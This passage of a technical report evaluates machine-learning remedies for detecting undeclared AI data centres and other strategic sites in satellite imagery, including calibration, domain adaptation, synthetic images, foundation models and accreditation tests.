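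*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how calibration changes as images get worse. The study added a simple classifier to each of 16 image networks, nearly all of them pretrained, and tested them on four collections of aerial and satellite images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and blur. On clear images, average accuracy was 0.84 and expected calibration error (ECE) was typically under 0.04. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy fell to 0.34. At the heaviest level it was 0.15, the networks' ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and nearly all the networks were overconfident.

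Thick cloud hides the scene, so no model could have stayed accurate. A calibrated model would have lowered its confidence to match its accuracy, but these models did not lower theirs enough. A developer also could not have used calibration on clear images to pick the safest network, because the correlation between the networks' calibration rankings on clear images and at the third level of cloud was only 0.07. The image changes were simulated and none involved a new country, so the figures can't be applied to a search abroad.

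The most common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a number T before the softmax. If the outputs are 4 and 0, setting T to 2 lowers the model's confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. Developers choose T using familiar images, and Lehmann and colleagues found that the correction could not make up for the loss of calibration on degraded ones. Averaging five classifiers didn't solve the problem either. A more elaborate method roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

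Even a perfect T would not help a two-class detector find more sites. T changes the scores but never their order, so analysts working down the list would open the same tiles in the same order.

Sending only the least confident predictions to an analyst fails for a related reason. It works if errors come with low confidence, but many in these tests did not. An analyst would have seen few of the mistakes made by the Air Force's missile detector, which had 90% confidence and 25% accuracy.

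### What each remedy needs

Warnings and better-calibrated scores do not change the detector itself. The methods below are meant to improve it, and they differ most in what information they require about a new design.

| Remedy | What it requires | Can it add a design with no labelled images? |
|---|---|---|
| New labels from the target region | Labelled local images | No |
| Domain adaptation | Unlabelled local images | No, unless the design resembles a known one |
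| Regional experts | Labelled images from many regions | No, unless one region has a similar design |
| Synthetic images | A model of the design, plus real images | Yes, if someone thinks of the design |
| Geospatial foundation models | Unlabelled images from around the world, plus some labels | No, unless the design resembles a known one |
| Vision-language models | A written description | Possibly, but tests are lacking |

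### New labels from the target region

The most direct remedy is to label images from the country in question and train on them. In the flood experiment described earlier, adding labeled American images to the Indian ones more than doubled the GLIP detector's score on American images.

A monitor can't collect labels for secret sites, but it can label the country's warehouses, factories and cold stores, which can help indirectly by reducing false alarms. In the previous section's hypothetical search of a million buildings, lowering the threshold raised recall from 0.3 to 0.7 but also raised false alarms from 1,000 to 10,000. If training on local warehouses removed nine-tenths of those false alarms and left the scores of real sites unchanged, the monitor could use the lower threshold and have only 1,000 false alarms to check.

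The second condition is harder to meet, because training a detector to ignore local warehouses also lowers the score of a data centre that looks like one. A smaller risk is that a building labelled "warehouse" is really a hidden site. If there were 20 hidden sites among a million buildings, a random sample of 10,000 would include at least one about 18% of the time. The detector would then learn to reject the design the monitor wants to find.

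### Adapting with unlabelled images

Unlabelled images of a closed country are easy to buy. Domain adaptation uses them to adjust a model trained on images from elsewhere. One approach, pseudo-labelling, runs the model on the new images, treats its confident predictions as correct labels, and trains the model on them. Another trains the network to produce features with similar statistics for both sets of images, so that a boundary between classes learned on one set should work on the other.

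*CoDEx* includes a test of six such methods on FMoW, the worldwide collection of images of buildings and land use on which FMoW-WILDS is based. The researchers trained the models on images from 100 countries and tested them on images from 50 others. An ordinary model averaged 51.6% accuracy. The adapted models, which had access to the test countries' images without the labels, scored between 51.3% and 52.1%.

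Both approaches inherently struggle with rare targets. If a detector gives an unfamiliar data centre a score of 0.02, pseudo-labelling records the tile as a confident negative and trains the detector to repeat the mistake. Matching statistics goes wrong when sites are much rarer in the target country than in the training data. Suppose half of the training tiles contain sites but only 1 in 2,000 of the new tiles does. Matching the two sets of features perfectly would give half of the new tiles features like those of training tiles with sites, even though nearly all of those new tiles would be empty.

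A newer variant adapts the model during use. In *MMEarth-Bench*, Gordon, Belongie and colleagues (2026) trained models on five environmental tasks, such as estimating plant biomass and soil nitrogen, with no labels from Africa. For each batch of new places, a model first reconstructed 12 kinds of data about them, including radar images, elevation and temperature. The reconstruction errors were used to update the model before it made its prediction.

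This improved the results on all five tasks, both in Africa and elsewhere. But for biomass, soil nitrogen and soil carbon in Africa, the benefit shrank as values became rarer and was about zero for the rarest. On the fifth task, predicting which mammals live in a place, the relative gains were instead larger for rarer species. The benchmark has no buildings, and even its rarest species had 173 African examples, so it is weak evidence about a country with a handful of secret sites. It does show that adaptation can help most where examples are common.

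### A panel of regional experts

The method that *CoDEx* proposes needs no images from the target country at all. It trains one expert for each region in the training data, in this case 100 countries. The experts share most of the network, and each has its own small final layer. During training, a learned table of similarities encourages experts from similar regions to work on one another's images. A separate selector then estimates from the image itself which experts are likely to be right, and combines their predictions:

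final prediction = Σ_d w_d · (prediction of expert d), where the weights w_d add up to 1

So a desert town in a new country might get most of its prediction from experts trained on other desert countries. On the 50 unseen countries, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.9%. None of the adaptation methods did as well, even though they had used the new countries' images. On a dataset for outlining buildings, the score rose only from 63.5 to 64.2.

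The researchers also calculated that always choosing the best expert for each image would give 91.1% accuracy. This figure overstates the possible gain because, with 100 experts and only 62 categories, at least one expert will often name the right category by luck.

Averaging also limits the combined score, which can't exceed the highest score from any expert because the weights add up to one. If no country in the training data has enclosed substations and every expert's score for such a site is 0.05 or less, the combined score will also be 0.05 or less. The method is therefore suited to familiar designs in an unfamiliar mixture of surroundings.

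### Synthetic images

Developers can also make training images of things they have rarely or never photographed. Spanier and colleagues tested this with radar images of offshore platforms. They trained detectors on four sea areas, including the Caspian and the coast of Brazil, and tested them on the North Sea, the Gulf of Mexico and the Persian Gulf. The weak point was groups of connected platforms, which had only 271 labelled examples. They studied the shapes of real groups, generated random ones with similar geometry, simulated their radar echoes and inserted the echoes into real images of empty sea.

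| Training data | Platforms found, of 3,960 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images, smaller model | 3,537 | 1,115 | 0.82 |
| Real images, larger model | 3,387 | 657 | 0.85 |
| Real and synthetic images, larger model | 3,523 | 348 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic images only, larger model | 13 | 52 | 0.01 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The synthetic images raised it from 0.85 to 0.90 in seas that had supplied no training images. For the larger model, they cut missed platforms from 573 to 437. Yet the smaller model had found slightly more platforms without synthetic images, though with three times as many false alarms. The comparison isn't exact, because the smaller model also treated single platforms and groups as one class. For a monitor that can tolerate false alarms, the synthetic images help less than one would expect from the F1 scores.

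The last row is the most important for secret sites. A detector trained on 15,000 synthetic objects and no real ones found almost nothing, probably because it learned details peculiar to the simulation. Spanier and colleagues suspect the simulated textures. If the same thing happened with data centres, a monitor couldn't cover a new design with synthetic images alone. Adding synthetic enclosed substations to real images of data centres might still work, since the detector would have real examples of everything else. However, this experiment didn't test a design that was absent from the real images.

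Researchers have made synthetic images of nuclear sites but have not yet shown that they help train detectors. In *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery*, Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues (2024) used a video-game engine to arrange reactors, cooling towers and other buildings into fictional power plants. They could set the viewing angle, time of day, cloud cover and number of cars in the car park. An image generator then made the pictures more realistic and added seasons or surroundings from a written prompt. The images were for an exercise in which people practise monitoring an agreement, and the researchers did not train a detector on them.

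Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects*, adapted an image generator using 202 real pictures of 185 nuclear plants. Paid crowdworkers rated realism from 1 to 5. Real pictures averaged 3.75 and the best synthetic set 3.50, but the sets that followed a prescribed layout scored only 2.29 to 3.02. A monitor would need to control the layout to depict a specific design. A standard automatic measure of image quality ranked the sets in almost the reverse order. Neither measure shows whether a detector would learn anything useful from the synthetic images, and the researchers note that suitable real images for such a test may be lacking.

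Hoster and colleagues also note that synthetic images can't cover designs that fall outside existing ideas of what a nuclear plant looks like. Those ideas shaped their own synthetic plants through the computer model, the real photograph used as a guide and the image generator's training data. Someone making synthetic images of enrichment plants in 1990 would probably have drawn centrifuge halls. If they had taken calutrons seriously, they could have drawn those too, before anyone had a picture of Tarmiya to label. Synthetic images are therefore one of the few remedies that can, in principle, cover a design before anyone finds an example.

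### Geospatial foundation models

A geospatial foundation model learns from a huge number of unlabelled satellite images before developers train it for a particular task. In a common form of this pretraining, the software hides part of each image and the model learns to fill it in. Developers then add a small output layer and train that layer, or sometimes the whole model, on labelled examples. Such models might transfer well because the unlabelled images can come from every continent.

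So far, the results are disappointing. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight of these models on 11 tasks with changes of place, time, scale, sensor or data source. The models performed about 20% worse after a shift, whatever their size or pretraining. They were about as robust as general image models, and even as models without any pretraining on unlabelled images. In the *CoDEx* test on 50 unseen countries, a foundation model called DOFA scored 51.3%, slightly below the ordinary model. *REOBench* (2025) found noticeable losses under 12 kinds of image corruption, but it tested only high-resolution optical images.

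The African test separates pretraining from labels. On four of the five tasks, all eight pretrained models that Gordon and colleagues compared did worse in Africa than in the regions that supplied labels. A model with no pretraining but access to all 12 kinds of data ranked fourth of ten in Africa. Pretraining helped more when labels were scarce. With only 5% of the training labels, the three models pretrained on several kinds of data outperformed the model without pretraining in familiar regions.

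That advantage could matter to a monitor with five examples of a design instead of 500. With no examples, pretraining offers much less. The pretraining images may well include the secret site, but nothing in them connects it with the label "data centre". The detector may find the site if its features are close to those of known data centres, but it won't if they are close to those of warehouses.

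Using a foundation model pretrained on satellite images might also make methods such as TARDIS less sensitive to unfamiliar images, because they rely on changes in the model's internal features. Lehmann and colleagues found that, under cloud and noise, models pretrained on satellite images showed smaller changes in these features than general image models did, but a larger increase in overconfidence. None of these studies tested the effect on detection methods directly.

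### Searching with a written description

A vision-language model learns from pairs of images and captions. In the CLIP family, one network turns an image into a list of numbers v, another turns a text into a list c, and training brings matching pairs closer together. The model can then score an image against any sentence:

similarity = (v · c) / (|v| |c|)

A monitor could compare each tile with "a large windowless hall beside a white building with power lines running into it" and with "a warehouse with loading bays", and flag the tiles that fit the first description better. More recent models can take a page of text and answer questions about an image. An analyst who learns that Chinese substations have roofs could therefore add a sentence to the text instead of collecting hundreds of labelled images.

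As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested written descriptions of strategic sites on a continent missing from the training data. The nearest evidence is indirect and comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who used CLIP to score how well their synthetic pictures of nuclear plants matched the prompts. Across six sets of pictures, CLIP's ranking had a correlation of 0.89 with people's ratings. But the image generators were built on CLIP, which may have biased the scores toward some sets. Every prompt was also for a nuclear plant, so the result doesn't show whether CLIP could distinguish one from a factory.

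GLIP and Grounding DINO, which also learned from images and text, lost accuracy in new regions like the other detectors in the flood and climate experiments. They were trained on labelled boxes for those experiments, so the results don't show how well they would find objects from a description. Testing this directly would take little effort. The test could use the feature lists from Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists as descriptions, and the known data centres in China and the UAE as targets, mixed with several thousand local warehouses.

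A description has the same limits as a synthetic image, since somebody has to think of the design. It must also mention a feature that is visible from above and that warehouses lack. A warehouse converted without changes to its exterior has no such feature to describe.

### Accreditation and leaving out whole countries

A developer can report a good result from a remedy without showing that it works abroad, so the choice of test matters as much as the method. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency doesn't appear to have published the test images, pass marks or results of its pilot scheme for accrediting computer-vision models, so outsiders can't tell whether it tests models on countries missing from their training data or checks their calibration. Developers seldom check calibration themselves. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on geospatial foundation models and found none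 that reported a calibration measure.

The most relevant test for a monitor is to leave out one country at a time. A developer with labelled sites in five countries trains five models, each on four of the countries, and tests each model on the fifth. If the recalls are 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.40, the average is 0.80, but an accreditor should ask about the 0.40, because the next country might resemble that one. A random split of all the images could have hidden this weakness.

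Few benchmarks make this possible. Gordon and colleagues note that benchmark creators rarely state whether a test set covers a whole region kept out of training or just contains different images. Even when a country's labels are left out, a model's pretraining may have included images of that country. This is acceptable for a monitor, which can also buy unlabelled images of its target, but the accreditor should record it.

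The small number of known sites is a bigger obstacle. If a country has five known sites and the model finds four, the 95% confidence interval for the model's recall there runs from 28% to 99%. Developers can test on several similar countries together, as Spanier and colleagues did with three whole seas, which they set aside for testing and which contained 3,960 platforms. There are too few AI data centres for a test of that size.

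Leaving out a country may also be too easy a test, because large companies repeat their designs across borders. A stricter test would leave out a design. For example, a developer could remove every Amazon data centre from the training data and measure how many of them the detector still finds without the usual fans as a cue. Repeating this for each owner or cooling system would show how well the detector finds designs missing from its training data, which is closer to the monitor's real problem.

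An accreditation also applies to one version of a model. The Maven contractors retrained theirs overnight during the invasion of Ukraine, and a model changed that quickly could lose an ability that an earlier test had confirmed. An accreditor could use images of the left-out countries and designs as a fixed test after every update. It would have to keep those images from the developers, or the images would soon end up in the training data.
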